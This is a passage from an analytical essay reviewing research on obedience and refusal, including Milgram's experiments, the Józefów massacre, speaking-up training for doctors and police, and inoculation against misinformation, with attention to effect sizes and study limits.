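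In two lesser-known conditions, the experimenter left the room and an actor posing as a fellow participant called for stronger shocks. Eleven of 20 participants went to the highest shock when the experimenter had put the actor in charge of the levels, compared with 4 of 20 when the actor only made suggestions. The groups are small, but the results suggest that people find it easier to refuse to give a stronger shock when the person proposing it has no authority to set the level.

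Raphaël Künstler (2024), as reported by Grzyb and Dolinski, divided Milgram's conditions by whether participants had to clash directly with the experimenter to stop. On average, 54.61% of participants went to the end in conditions that required a clash, compared with 11.25% in those that didn't. Other differences between the conditions may explain part of the gap, because Milgram didn't vary the need for a clash on its own. The free-choice condition, for instance, removed both the clash and the order.

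The social psychologist Lee Ross suggested in 1988 that far fewer people would have obeyed if Milgram had given them a button to press when they wanted to quit. Many participants objected but didn't manage to quit, and a button would have let them do so without arguing.

Experiments by Emilie Caspar's group suggest that giving people a button for disobeying may not be enough to get them to disobey. In the group's task, participants can disobey just by pressing the other button, and nobody argues with those who do. Yet in the brain-scanner pilots, no one disobeyed. Tricoche and colleagues explain that participants thought disobeying would bias the study.

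The researchers then added a sentence telling participants "you are not obliged to follow my instructions" and that the decision was ultimately theirs. Refusals became common, but everyone in the main studies heard this sentence, so its effect can only be judged by comparison with the pilot sessions. Participants were not randomly assigned to the pilots or the main studies, so other differences between the two could have contributed.

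The beetle experiments by Götz and colleagues are a better comparison. In those experiments, 81% of people obeyed a plain order, but 35% obeyed when reminded that the decision was theirs. That difference is much larger than the one the learner's proviso made, and it came from changing what the authority said rather than what the victim said.

General assurances that people can withdraw seem to have less effect. Burger told his participants at least three times that they could withdraw and keep their payment, but 70% were willing to go past 150 volts. He gave these assurances before the shocks began, and the experimenter then pressed anyone who hesitated to continue. Caspar's group told participants that they could disobey the orders, and nobody pressed them afterwards. People may treat a general right to withdraw as a formality if the person in front of them acts as though it doesn't exist.

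Someone who stops after the experimenter has said that obeying is optional is hardly defying authority. This doesn't matter if the goal is to protect the victim, but it does if the goal is to find out who would refuse when a superior insists. Permission makes stopping much easier, so the people who stop may include many who would have obeyed under pressure.

Permission to disobey may also do little to help people tell harmful orders from harmless ones. In the scanner studies, the sentence giving permission covered every instruction, including orders not to give a shock, so it could have made people more willing to disobey both harmful and harmless orders. A narrower instruction, such as telling people to stop whenever the other person withdraws consent, would give them a reason to treat the two differently.

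### An offer to stand aside

The best-known historical case of an authority offering a way out comes from the Holocaust. Navarick takes his account of it from the historian Christopher Browning's book *Ordinary Men*. In July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled almost 500 men of the German Reserve Police Battalion 101 at Józefów, in occupied Poland, and told them they were to kill Jewish civilians. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who stepped forward. Only 10 to 12 did. The battalion shot at least 1,500 people that day.

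More men withdrew once the killing had begun. Browning estimates that 10 to 20% of those in the firing squads quit. Some left after a doctor had taught them how to shoot, but most of those who quit had already killed at least one person. Their officers always released them, though sometimes grudgingly.

Only about 2% of the battalion took the explicit exit offered at the start, even though the commander himself offered it. The men had only just learned what they were to do, and anyone who accepted had to step out in front of his comrades. Afterward, the men who stayed looked down on those who had left as weak. In postwar interrogations, the men who had quit mostly spoke of physical revulsion. One said he didn't realize until years later that the killings were wrong.

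This fits Navarick's view that people quit to escape distress. But the men gave their accounts under interrogation and had reasons to misrepresent what they had thought and done, although Browning considered many of the accounts unusually frank. Their revulsion could also have had a moral source that they didn't recognise or couldn't put into words. The victims at Józefów had also never consented to anything, so there was no moment when consent ended, as there was at 150 volts.

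Nobody knows how many men would have quit without Trapp's offer. The offer may have mattered most later in the day, by showing the other officers that they should excuse men who wanted to stop. When part of the battalion helped carry out another massacre at Lomazy the following month, the commanders made no such offer, and none of the men who began shooting asked to stop.

But we can't attribute the difference between the massacres to the missing offer. At Lomazy, a unit of auxiliaries did much of the shooting, and the policemen relieved them in short shifts and fired from farther away. The policemen had also killed before, and those who had withdrawn at Józefów had faced their comrades' contempt. These conditions would have made withdrawal less likely even if Trapp had repeated his offer.

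At Józefów, leaving a firing squad also did not save the victims, because other men kept killing, whereas in Milgram's laboratory the shocks ended when the teacher refused. An exit that only lets an individual step aside can therefore increase the number of refusers without reducing the harm.

The evidence that exit points cause refusal is strongest when an authority makes clear, while giving the order, that people may decline. The evidence is weaker for the learner's demand to be released at 150 volts. Protests evidently led some people to refuse who would otherwise have obeyed, but early protests seem to have produced about as many refusers as late ones. Stopping at 150 volts therefore mainly shows who was ready to refuse. Adding a similar moment to another procedure would probably make those people stop sooner but persuade few others to refuse.

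## Does rehearsing a refusal make people refuse?

An exit point mainly helps people who are already prepared to refuse. An organisation that wants more people to refuse has to prepare more of them, perhaps by having them practise what refusers say and do. The recordings of Milgram's sessions show how untrained people refused.

### What refusers say

Hollander (2015), in *The repertoire of resistance*, analysed transcripts of 117 of Milgram's sessions and found that participants resisted the experimenter's orders in six ways. Jarrett (2015), in *The six forms of resistance shown by participants*, describes three as indirect and three as open.

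Indirect:

- Silence and hesitation: the participant delays after an order to continue.
- Imprecations: he groans, sighs or swears, often when the learner cries out.
- Laughter: he laughs after an order, usually uneasily. Earlier writers took this for sadism, but Hollander thinks it was a way of showing that he could cope.

Open:

- Addressing the learner: he asks the learner, for example, whether he is happy to go on.
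- Prompting the experimenter: he asks whether they really have to continue, or points out that the learner is in pain.
- Stop attempts: he says that he can't or won't continue.

Of the refusers, 98% tried to stop at least once, compared with 19% of those who obeyed to the end. According to Hollander, both groups used all six forms of resistance, including addressing the learner, but differed in how and how often they used them. Jarrett, however, writes that only refusers addressed the learner.

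*Infamous study of humanity’s ‘dark side’* (Barncard, 2015) reports that most refusers just said something like "I can't do this anymore", though Hollander had expected to hear them yell at the experimenter or try to open the learner's door. Refusers also began to resist earlier than obedient participants and used more of the six forms of resistance.

About four in five obedient participants never said they wanted to stop, and some of them may have objected without knowing how to turn an objection into a refusal. Someone who tells the experimenter that the learner is in pain still leaves the decision to the experimenter. Training could easily teach people a short sentence for refusing without asking his permission. Hollander's colleague Douglas Maynard thinks learning to resist respectfully could also help a copilot in an emergency, or a teacher whose principal orders them to punish a pupil.

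But the 98% figure doesn't show that stop attempts lead to refusal, because a stop attempt is almost part of the definition of refusing. Milgram's experimenter ended a session only if the participant kept refusing, so nearly every refuser had to say so. Similarly, nearly everyone who resigns has told their employer they are leaving, but practising the announcement wouldn't make people resign.

The obedient participants who made stop attempts are more informative, because they tried to stop and then gave in when the experimenter told them to continue. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 117 people were refusers. About 57 refusers and 11 obedient participants would then have made a stop attempt, so roughly one in six of those who tried to stop would have gone on to 450 volts. Teaching these people an opening sentence would have achieved little, because they needed practice in what to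 say after the experimenter replied.

The reasons people gave may also have mattered. Hollander and Maynard (2016) distinguish resistance that concerns the participant from resistance that concerns the other person. PsyPost reports that refusers commonly said they would want the experiment to stop if they were the learner, or that the learner should decide. Both refusers and obedient participants gave reasons about themselves, such as the risk of legal trouble. An experimenter can answer that worry by accepting responsibility, but this doesn't answer the objection that the learner wants to leave. Reasons about the learner might therefore work better in a script. Alternatively, people who cared more about the learner may simply have been more determined to stop.

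### Does it help to know about Milgram?

Telling people about Milgram's results would take much less work than training them. In 1973, the psychologist Kenneth Gergen argued that people who learn about a psychological effect can free themselves from it. If so, obedience should have fallen as the experiments became famous.

Blass (1999) looked for such a fall in six of Milgram's conditions and 14 replications, published between 1963 and 1985. Obedience rates ranged from 28% to 91%, but their correlation with year of publication was .002. With only 20 results, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.44 to .44, so Blass could have missed a moderate decline. Year of publication is also a poor measure of what participants knew, especially if researchers turned away people who had heard of the experiment, as Burger later did.

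Caspar's volunteers provide more direct evidence. The participants in her earlier experiments were university students who knew Milgram's work, and about 3% of them disobeyed. Caspar reports that almost all the participants in her 2021 study knew it too, yet most said they had disobeyed on purpose. Hardly any said they had done so because they thought the study was about disobedience. Since knowledge of Milgram was common in both cases, it can't explain why disobedience was rare in the earlier experiments but frequent in the 2021 study.

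Knowing about Milgram may still have reduced obedience. Neither set of experiments could test this, because neither included a comparison group that had never heard of him. Caspar also suggests that participants may not have connected her task with Milgram's, because her shocks were real.

In an unpublished 1982 study that Blass describes, Shelton had 24 people read a detailed account of Milgram's obedience experiment and questioned them about it. She then asked them to play the experimenter in a similar study, where they had to order a teacher to give a learner increasingly strong shocks. She told them that the learner was an actor, but not that the teacher was one too. As the shocks rose, the teacher grew anxious and angry, complained of stomach pains and begged to stop. Even so, 22 of the 24 participants ordered the teacher to continue to 450 volts.

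Blass concludes that Shelton's participants failed to see the parallel between the teacher's obedience to them and their own obedience to Shelton. What they had learned about a man at a shock generator evidently didn't transfer to a different role with a different victim. But the harm was milder than in Milgram's experiment, since they knew that the learner felt nothing and only the teacher's distress seemed real. Shelton also had no comparison group that went without the reading, so although the reading didn't prevent obedience, it may still have had some effect.

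Knowledge might help people earlier, by letting them avoid such situations. Blass quotes a letter to Milgram from a man who had taken part in a similar experiment in Minnesota in 1967. The man wrote that he now found it easier to recognise and avoid places where authority matters a lot, such as the army, than to defy authority once he was inside one. An obedience experiment can't detect this benefit, because its participants are already facing an authority.

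### A lesson that seems to have worked

Lessons about psychology may have more effect in other situations. InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, a page for students, describes an experiment in which Beaman and colleagues taught 40 psychology students why bystanders often fail to help. For example, people assume that somebody else will act, or take others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Half of these students watched a film and half heard a lecture, each 50 minutes long. Half of another 40 students heard a lecture about obesity, and the other half had no lesson.

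Two weeks later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, each student came across a man lying on the floor. A companion who was working for the researchers ignored the man. Of the students who had learned about bystanders, 42.5% did something to help, compared with 25% of the others.

If each percentage is based on 40 students, they represent 17 and 10 students, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −3 to 38 percentage points. The lesson probably helped, but the experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

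The students' situation also suited teaching better than that of Milgram's participants. A student who sees a man on the floor and a companion who doesn't react may be unsure whether anything is wrong, and the lesson explained why the companion's calm was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Many of Milgram's participants already thought something was wrong and said so. They found it hard to act on that belief while someone told them to continue, and Beaman's students had no such instruction to resist.

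### Predicting your own refusal

Imagining a request and deciding in advance how to respond is a simple kind of rehearsal. The psychologist Steven Sherman tested it in 1980 by asking people to predict whether they would agree to a request. In one experiment, the request was to write an essay in favour of banning opposite-sex visits to student dormitories, whatever their own opinion.

Yamaguchi (2007) describes the procedure in *反応性の問題と予測妥当性の自己発生*, a Japanese article on how asking people about their intentions changes what they do. Female students in one group predicted whether they would write the essay, while those in a comparison group heard only that someone might ask them to. Two weeks later, a different person, who pretended to be unconnected to the earlier visitor, asked them to write it. In the comparison group, 14 of 21 agreed, compared with 5 of the 15 who had made a prediction.

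Sherman ran two similar experiments, one with a request to sing the American national anthem over the telephone and the other with a request to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) gives the results of all three experiments.

| Request | Agreed, with no prediction | Predicted they would agree | Agreed, after predicting |
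|---|---|---|---|
| Write the essay | 67% | 29% | 33% |
| Sing the anthem | 68% | 44% | 42% |
| Collect for charity | 4% | 48% | 31% |

Most people who weren't asked to predict what they would do agreed to write an essay they didn't believe in, and hardly any agreed to help the charity. People who made a prediction first refused the essay more often and agreed to help the charity more often. Spangenberg and Greenwald suggest that predicting makes people notice a gap between their principles and their behaviour, and change their behaviour to close it.

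This pattern is encouraging because training should improve discernment, not just make people refuse more often. If people had simply refused more often, fewer would have volunteered for the charity. But each request went to different people, so the experiments don't show that any one person became better at telling the requests apart.

The groups were also small, so the 95% interval for the difference in refusal rates on the essay is wide, from about 2 to 65 percentage points. Ten of the 11 students who predicted that they would refuse did refuse, but that figure overstates the effect of predicting, because a third of the comparison group refused without making a prediction.

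Later research has found smaller effects. Spangenberg and Greenwald combined 11 tests and found an average correlation of .13. In one of the tests, on cheating, 51% of students who had predicted their behaviour completed a take-home quiz honestly, compared with 29% of those who hadn't. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) analysed 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of a group would refuse without preparation, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 60%. Even this may be too high, because there are signs that studies of health behaviour were more likely to be published if their results were positive. Yamaguchi notes that many attempts to reproduce Sherman's pattern have failed.

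The effect of asking people to predict their own behavior may depend on who asks. In a fundraising campaign, asking made no difference to whether university alumni pledged money (46% pledged either way). The researchers thought the alumni had seen the question as manipulation, because the caller represented the university that wanted the donation. Employees might be just as suspicious of a manager who asks whether they would ever disobey.

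No obedience experiment seems to have used Sherman's method of asking people to predict their behaviour and then testing the same people. Milgram and the Palermo researchers compared people's predictions with the behaviour of others, so their results don't show whether predicting a refusal makes it more likely. The effect might well be weaker in an obedience experiment than in Sherman's studies, where no experimenter stood beside people telling them they had no choice.

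### If-then plans

An if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention, specifies when and how someone will act, whereas a prediction commits them only to an outcome. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a 2006 meta-analysis, gives the form as "If situation Y is encountered, then I will initiate goal-directed behavior X!" A participant in Milgram's experiment could have planned, "If the learner asks to be let out, I will take my hands off the switches and say that I'm not going on."

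The plan is supposed to work by linking a cue to a response in advance, so that the person doesn't have to weigh up what to do under pressure. This could help with gradual escalation, where no single step seems to require a decision, because the plan specifies a step at which to stop.

The 2006 meta-analysis covered 94 tests and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covered 642 tests. According to The Behavioral Scientist, its average benefit was much smaller, at 0.36 across all outcomes and 0.27 for changes in behaviour. One method of correcting for selective publication reduced the overall figure to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. The benefit therefore appears real but modest.

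Silicon Canals reports that plans worked better when people put them in explicit if-then form, were highly motivated and rehearsed them. This supports including rehearsal in refusal training, though the evidence comes partly from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

An if-then plan could improve discernment because it specifies when to refuse (the cue) as well as how. Someone who plans to refuse when another person withdraws consent has no reason to refuse harmless orders. But the exact cue may never occur. In the version of Milgram's experiment where the learner only pounded on the wall, a participant who planned to refuse when the learner asked to leave would have had to recognise the pounding as that request. No trial seems to have tested a plan whose cue was an order to hurt someone.

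### Challenging a senior doctor

Hospitals offer a closer test, because a junior doctor or nurse may have to contradict a superior to protect a patient. Training usually uses a simulator, where a mannequin is the patient and an actor or colleague plays a superior who makes a mistake. This lets instructors create realistic pressure without putting anyone at risk.

Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Teaching Residents the Two-Challenge Rule*, taught 40 junior anaesthetists to raise a concern a second time if they got no satisfactory answer, and then to take further action. The trainees went through a simulated case, discussed it with an instructor who taught them the rule, and then went through another. They challenged the senior doctors more often and more effectively in the second case. But the study had no comparison group, so they may have improved simply because they had become used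 to the simulator or worked out what the instructors wanted.

*Challenging Authority During an Emergency* (Friedman et al., 2017) addresses part of this question with a randomised trial. The researchers taught some junior doctors how to challenge a superior's decision and gave others general crisis training. Two weeks later, each doctor faced a simulated emergency in which a senior colleague, secretly working for the researchers, made clearly wrong decisions about a patient who couldn't breathe. Raters who didn't know which training each doctor had received scored the doctors' responses on a scale from saying nothing to trying to take over the case. The doctors who had learned to challenge a superior scored higher.

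This is some of the best evidence that practice can help people stand up to authority, because the comparison was randomised and the doctors took a realistic test two weeks after the lesson. However, two weeks is a short time, and the doctors may have recognised that the test was about what they had been taught.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer et al., 2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who attended the workshop first did not speak up significantly more when a surgeon, a nurse or a fellow anaesthetist did something questionable. A trial this small can reliably detect only large differences, of about 33 percentage points if half of the untrained group speaks up, so the workshop may still have had a moderate benefit. Experienced doctors may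 also have firmer habits than trainees, and a single workshop may be too little to change them.

An exercise with 44 Norwegian military cadets shows why people need to practice speaking up separately from refusing. After five days with almost no sleep, the cadets received an order to fire on a camp. They had been led to expect dummies, but the figures in the camp were living people. The instructors had secretly disabled the weapons. Twenty-six cadets tried to fire. Of the 18 who didn't, 16 had noticed that the figures were alive, but only one tried to warn the others.

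### Saying no to drugs

Schools have tried refusal practice on a far larger scale. Drug Abuse Resistance Education (D.A.R.E.), which began in Los Angeles in 1983, sent police officers into American classrooms to teach children about drugs and how to refuse them. *How Effective Is Drug Abuse Resistance Education?* (Ennett et al., 1994) combined eight evaluations of the programme. D.A.R.E. improved knowledge by 0.42 standard deviations and social skills, including resistance to peer pressure, by 0.19, but reduced drug use by only 0.06. A meta-analysis by West and O'Neal (2004) found almost no effect on drug use.

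The children learned something about refusing but used drugs about as much as before, so a programme can teach a skill without changing behaviour. Evaluators who test only whether trainees can act out a refusal in class would miss this failure.

The officers' teaching might have been at fault, since D.A.R.E. relied heavily on lectures. But *Preventing Alcohol, Marijuana, and Cigarette Use Among Adolescents* (Hansen and Graham, 1991) reported a similar result. Hansen and Graham randomly assigned Californian junior high schools to teach pupils how to refuse offers, correct their exaggerated beliefs about how many other pupils used drugs and approved of drug use, do both, or do neither. A year later, correcting these beliefs had reduced alcohol, marijuana and cigarette use, but refusal training had made no significant difference.

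The most likely explanation is that refusal skills help only people who want to refuse. A teenager who thinks everyone drinks may accept a beer because he wants one, in which case knowing how to decline politely doesn't help him. Correcting that belief changes what he wants, or at least what he thinks he has to do to fit in.

Practising refusal may help more in obedience experiments than in D.A.R.E. Milgram's participants rarely gave severe shocks when they could choose the level, and many protested while they obeyed. They already had a motive to refuse, which many D.A.R.E. pupils lacked. But some also wanted to help the research, which would have given them a reason to continue even if they were good at saying no.

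### Police officers who stop a colleague

Police forces increasingly require officers to intervene when a colleague uses excessive force, but a written rule may not make them do it, just as knowing about Milgram's experiments may not make people resist. Minneapolis already had such a rule in May 2020, when Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck. Thomas Lane, a new officer, asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side. Chauvin, who had 19 years' experience, said no, and Lane didn't insist. In Hollander's terms, Lane prompted the person in charge but made no stop attempt.

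Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE), a programme based at Georgetown University's law school, tries to prepare officers for this moment. It grew out of a scheme in New Orleans. Officers learn why bystanders stay passive and act out stopping a colleague, first with a question, then with a direct challenge and, if necessary, physically. The programme also asks police chiefs to protect officers who intervene, because the training is of little use to officers who expect to lose their jobs for applying it.

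ABLE contains most of what a designer of refusal training would want, but there is little evidence of its effect on conduct. Evaluations of this kind of training have mostly surveyed officers' attitudes and their confidence that they would intervene. Conduct is hard to measure because a successful intervention may leave no record. A fall in complaints about force after a department adopts the programme would be hard to attribute to the training, because the department is probably changing other rules as well.

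### What soldiers say they would do

Military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, so they have to tell the two apart. Carpenter and Santoso (2025) surveyed 818 active-duty American troops for *Most troops understand duty to disobey illegal orders*. Only 9% said they would "obey any order". But when asked about particular orders, only a third to a half said they would refuse to torture prisoners, shoot or starve civilians, or use a nuclear bomb against a city. Many who accepted the duty in general therefore didn't apply it to some of the clearest cases.

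The order of the questions affected the troops' answers. Of those who began with the question about a nuclear bomb, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first written about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for this difference is roughly 6 to 20 percentage points. Telling troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised their stated willingness to disobey by eight points.

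These results are promising for a few minutes' thought, but they measure what people said in a survey immediately after the prompt. In Palermo, about four times as many students predicted a refusal as actually refused. Soldiers have more to lose than students, since a court martial can punish them for disobeying an order that turns out to be lawful. Carpenter and Santoso note that training and social pressure also make disobedience hard.

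Longer military courses have the same weakness. In 2007 and 2008, officers in an American-led division in Iraq discussed ethics with their soldiers for 60 to 90 minutes. Three months later, the number who said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian had risen by almost 55%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and nobody recorded whether more soldiers actually reported anyone. Officers who took a five-day course at the Swiss Military Academy got better at analysing moral dilemmas and still had much of the improvement six months later. But they gave their answers in essays, so the results don't show whether they would refuse an order.

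### Which ingredients have support

Research on if-then plans gives some support for repetition, since rehearsed plans tended to work better. The evidence for a scripted phrase is more mixed. Recordings of Milgram's experiments show that a plain sentence can be enough to begin a refusal, but some people said one and then obeyed. Rules for what people should do after a superior dismisses their objection, such as the two-challenge rule, address that failure directly.

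The separate effects of realistic pressure and feedback are harder to judge because trainers usually combine them. Friedman's trial shows that a training package can work, but not which part of it helped. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same script and have only one group practise it against a superior who argues back, or give only one group feedback. The drug programmes suggest that such practice would not help people who see nothing wrong with the request.

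None of these trials of practice measured whether people refused a direct order to harm someone. Friedman's comes closest, because the senior doctor's decisions would have endangered a real patient, but the trainees had to object to mistakes rather than to deliberate harm. Shelton's participants did give harmful orders on her instructions, but they had only read about obedience and had not practised refusing.

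The best trials also give little evidence of whether trainees can tell when a decision should be challenged. The senior doctor in Friedman's trial was clearly wrong, so trainees scored higher the more firmly they challenged him. A trainee who had learned to challenge every decision would have scored just as well, but in a real emergency could delay treatment the patient needs.

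## Does inoculation against persuasion protect people from pressure by authority?

Inoculation prepares people for the arguments a superior may use, whereas practising a refusal prepares them for what they will have to say. The trainer shows people a weakened version of a persuasive argument along with a rebuttal, so that they can resist the full version later. The American psychologist William McGuire developed this method in the early 1960s and named it after vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus to prepare it for the disease.

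### McGuire's experiments

McGuire started with beliefs that almost everyone accepts and nobody bothers to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. He thought people avoid arguments against what they believe, so they never learn to answer them and are easily swayed when they have to listen to a strong attack. Giving them more reasons for the belief doesn't help much, because people who have never heard it challenged see no use for the reasons. Warning them that others attack the belief makes them feel threatened, which motivates them to prepare a defence. They then learn how to defend it from a weak version of the attack, presented with a rebuttal.

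McGuire's first published experiment supported this idea. Fransen (2023) recounts that people who had read weakened counterarguments changed their minds less after a strong attack on their belief than people who had read only reasons for it, or nothing.

McGuire's *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs Against Persuasion* (1961) compared several treatments on 168 students at the University of Illinois. McGuire told the students he was developing a test of analytical thinking and had them underline the main points in passages about four health beliefs. Supportive passages gave two reasons for a belief, while refutational passages mentioned two arguments against it and rebutted them. One refutational passage, about the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year, answered the objection that check-ups would swamp medical services.

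Most students also read a detailed attack on the belief. It made two arguments, either the ones they had seen rebutted or new ones. At the end, students rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale. The table shows the averages for those who read the defence before the attack.

| Defence | Attack used the rebutted arguments | Attack used new arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.94 |
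| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Students who read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44, so the attack alone lowered belief by 2.50 points. The share of this damage that rebuttals prevented when the attack reused the same arguments was:

(12.16 − 9.94) / (12.44 − 9.94) ≈ 89%

Rebuttals alone prevented about 1% of the damage from new arguments. Rebuttals combined with supporting reasons prevented 52% of the damage from new arguments and 63% of the damage from arguments that had already been rebutted.

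These percentages are rough because some groups had only 24 people. Students who read rebuttals but no attack averaged 11.30, lower than students who read the same rebuttals and then an attack. An attack is unlikely to strengthen a belief, so chance probably explains much of that difference.

The supportive passages strengthened belief the most before any attack, to 13.48, but gave the least protection. People's confidence at the end of a course is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist pressure later. Police training evaluations that ask officers whether they feel confident about stopping a colleague have the same weakness.

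Rebuttals had protected people against new arguments in two earlier studies, one by Papageorgis and McGuire. Those studies left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, whereas the 1961 experiment took place in one session. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of further defences once they realise others can attack their belief.

McGuire also found that students who read a prepared rebuttal resisted the same arguments better than those who had to write their own, probably because the writers had never defended such beliefs before and wrote weak rebuttals. Reading had a smaller advantage when the arguments were new.

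### How large is the effect, and how long does it last?

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) combined the results of 54 tests. On average, inoculated people resisted persuasion better than untreated people by 0.43 standard deviations, and better than people given supportive treatment by 0.22. If resistance follows a bell curve, the first figure means that about two-thirds of inoculated people would resist better than the average untreated person. Inoculation protected people about as well against new arguments as against rebutted ones, so McGuire's 1961 result for new arguments looks like an exception. Banas and Rains found no clear sign that people resisted better when they felt more threatened, although the theory gives threat a central role.

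Most recent research tests inoculation against misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, found that it reduced belief in false or misleading content by 0.36 standard deviations. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combined 40 studies from 2020 to 2024 with 85,373 participants and found almost the same effect, 0.35. The two reviews probably share many studies, so they don't fully confirm each other.

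In many of these studies, researchers teach people to recognise manipulative techniques instead of rebutting particular claims. In the online game Bad News, which more than a million people have played, players gain followers by spreading misinformation through techniques such as impersonating someone, stirring up outrage and inventing conspiracies. Short videos teach similar lessons, for example about misleading emotional language.

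*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly the effects of inoculation fade in five experiments with 11,759 people. Some participants received a booster, a second treatment eight or nine days after the first. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Treatment | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
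|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Short video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days, and the rest faded more slowly. This counts against McGuire's suggestion that protection grows at first as people work out their own defences. The text dealt with a misleading petition which suggests that scientists disagree about global warming. After reading both, people thought the scientific consensus was stronger than they had at the start (92%, up from 85%), so they had evidently learned a fact about the consensus as well as how to resist the petition's argument.

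The evidence on how long the effect of the videos lasts is inconsistent. In the largest video experiment, the effect was still significant after 29 days without a booster, but Maertens and colleagues, discussing their video studies as a whole, write that it lost significance within two weeks.

In that experiment, people who watched a booster reminding them how manipulative language works showed an effect of 0.44 at the end of the month, compared with 0.26 for those reminded of the threat from misinformation and 0.23 for those who had no booster. How much people remembered also predicted resistance better than how motivated they felt. A refresher course for employees should therefore probably review what to do and spend less time on how dangerous a bad order can be.

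### Do people just become more suspicious?

Someone who has learned to doubt everything will reject more false claims, but also more true ones. To find out whether inoculation has this effect, researchers need to measure how often people reject each kind of claim. Similarly, a test of whether people can tell which orders to obey needs to include proper orders as well as wrongful ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (2023), reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. They used signal detection theory to measure how well people distinguish true news from false separately from their general tendency to call news false. When the true and false items were comparable, the games made players more likely to call both kinds false but no better at telling them apart.

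Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, found the same pattern in new data. Four teams of students at the University of Victoria had 353 people rate tweets before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Bad News reduced belief in false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations, confirming earlier results, but it also reduced belief in true tweets by 0.51.

The clearest exception was a study of 1,002 people at Indian universities, whose discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations after playing Bad News. Everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The improvement almost disappeared, at 0.04 standard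 deviations. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.30 but could have missed a very small one.

Supporters of inoculation have replied with more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of analysis to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious in general.

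Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, takes this as real support for inoculation but points out that all 33 experiments came from the researchers' own group. Adding more of these experiments doesn't remove any flaw they share, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot. In the first large test of Bad News, for example, the researchers had made up the false headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported, and players already rated the true ones near the top of the scale before the game.

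*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reaches the opposite conclusion from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more willing to call news false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people improved their discernment without making them more suspicious, so at least some of their mistakes came from a lack of effort rather than a lack of skill.

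Some of the extra suspicion may come from how researchers run the tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, mentions studies in which people see more false items than true ones. Graham and colleagues used 24 false tweets and eight true ones, so participants had good reason to expect most to be false. But the people who played Tetris saw the same mixture and became only slightly more suspicious, so the mixture can't explain the whole effect.

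More suspicion would also be a bigger problem than it might seem, because people already tend to doubt too much. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) compared people's mistakes about true and false news in 303 results from 40 countries. In 203 of those results, people made more mistakes about true news.

The dispute is not settled, but the evidence that Bad News mainly makes people more suspicious is strong because it comes from both independent experiments and reanalyses of its supporters' own data. The results for videos are better but still mixed. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested three videos on 1,583 people in *Development and validation of six inoculation videos that prebunk manipulation tactics*. All three videos helped people detect manipulative content and left their view of other content unchanged, but only one clearly improved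 their ability to tell the two apart.

Feedback may help players of inoculation games become better at telling true from false, rather than only more suspicious. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that showed players whether they had judged items correctly. Seabrooke and colleagues report that in one of these experiments, people who only played Bad News became more suspicious by 0.35 standard deviations and no better at telling true from false. Among those who also did the exercises, suspicion rose by only 0.16 and discernment improved slightly, by 0.06.

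Training in refusal could go wrong in the same way. A nurse who has practised only on wrongful orders may learn always to refuse. Trainers could reduce this risk by mixing in proper orders that look suspicious at first, and telling trainees when they refuse one by mistake.

### Recognising false authorities

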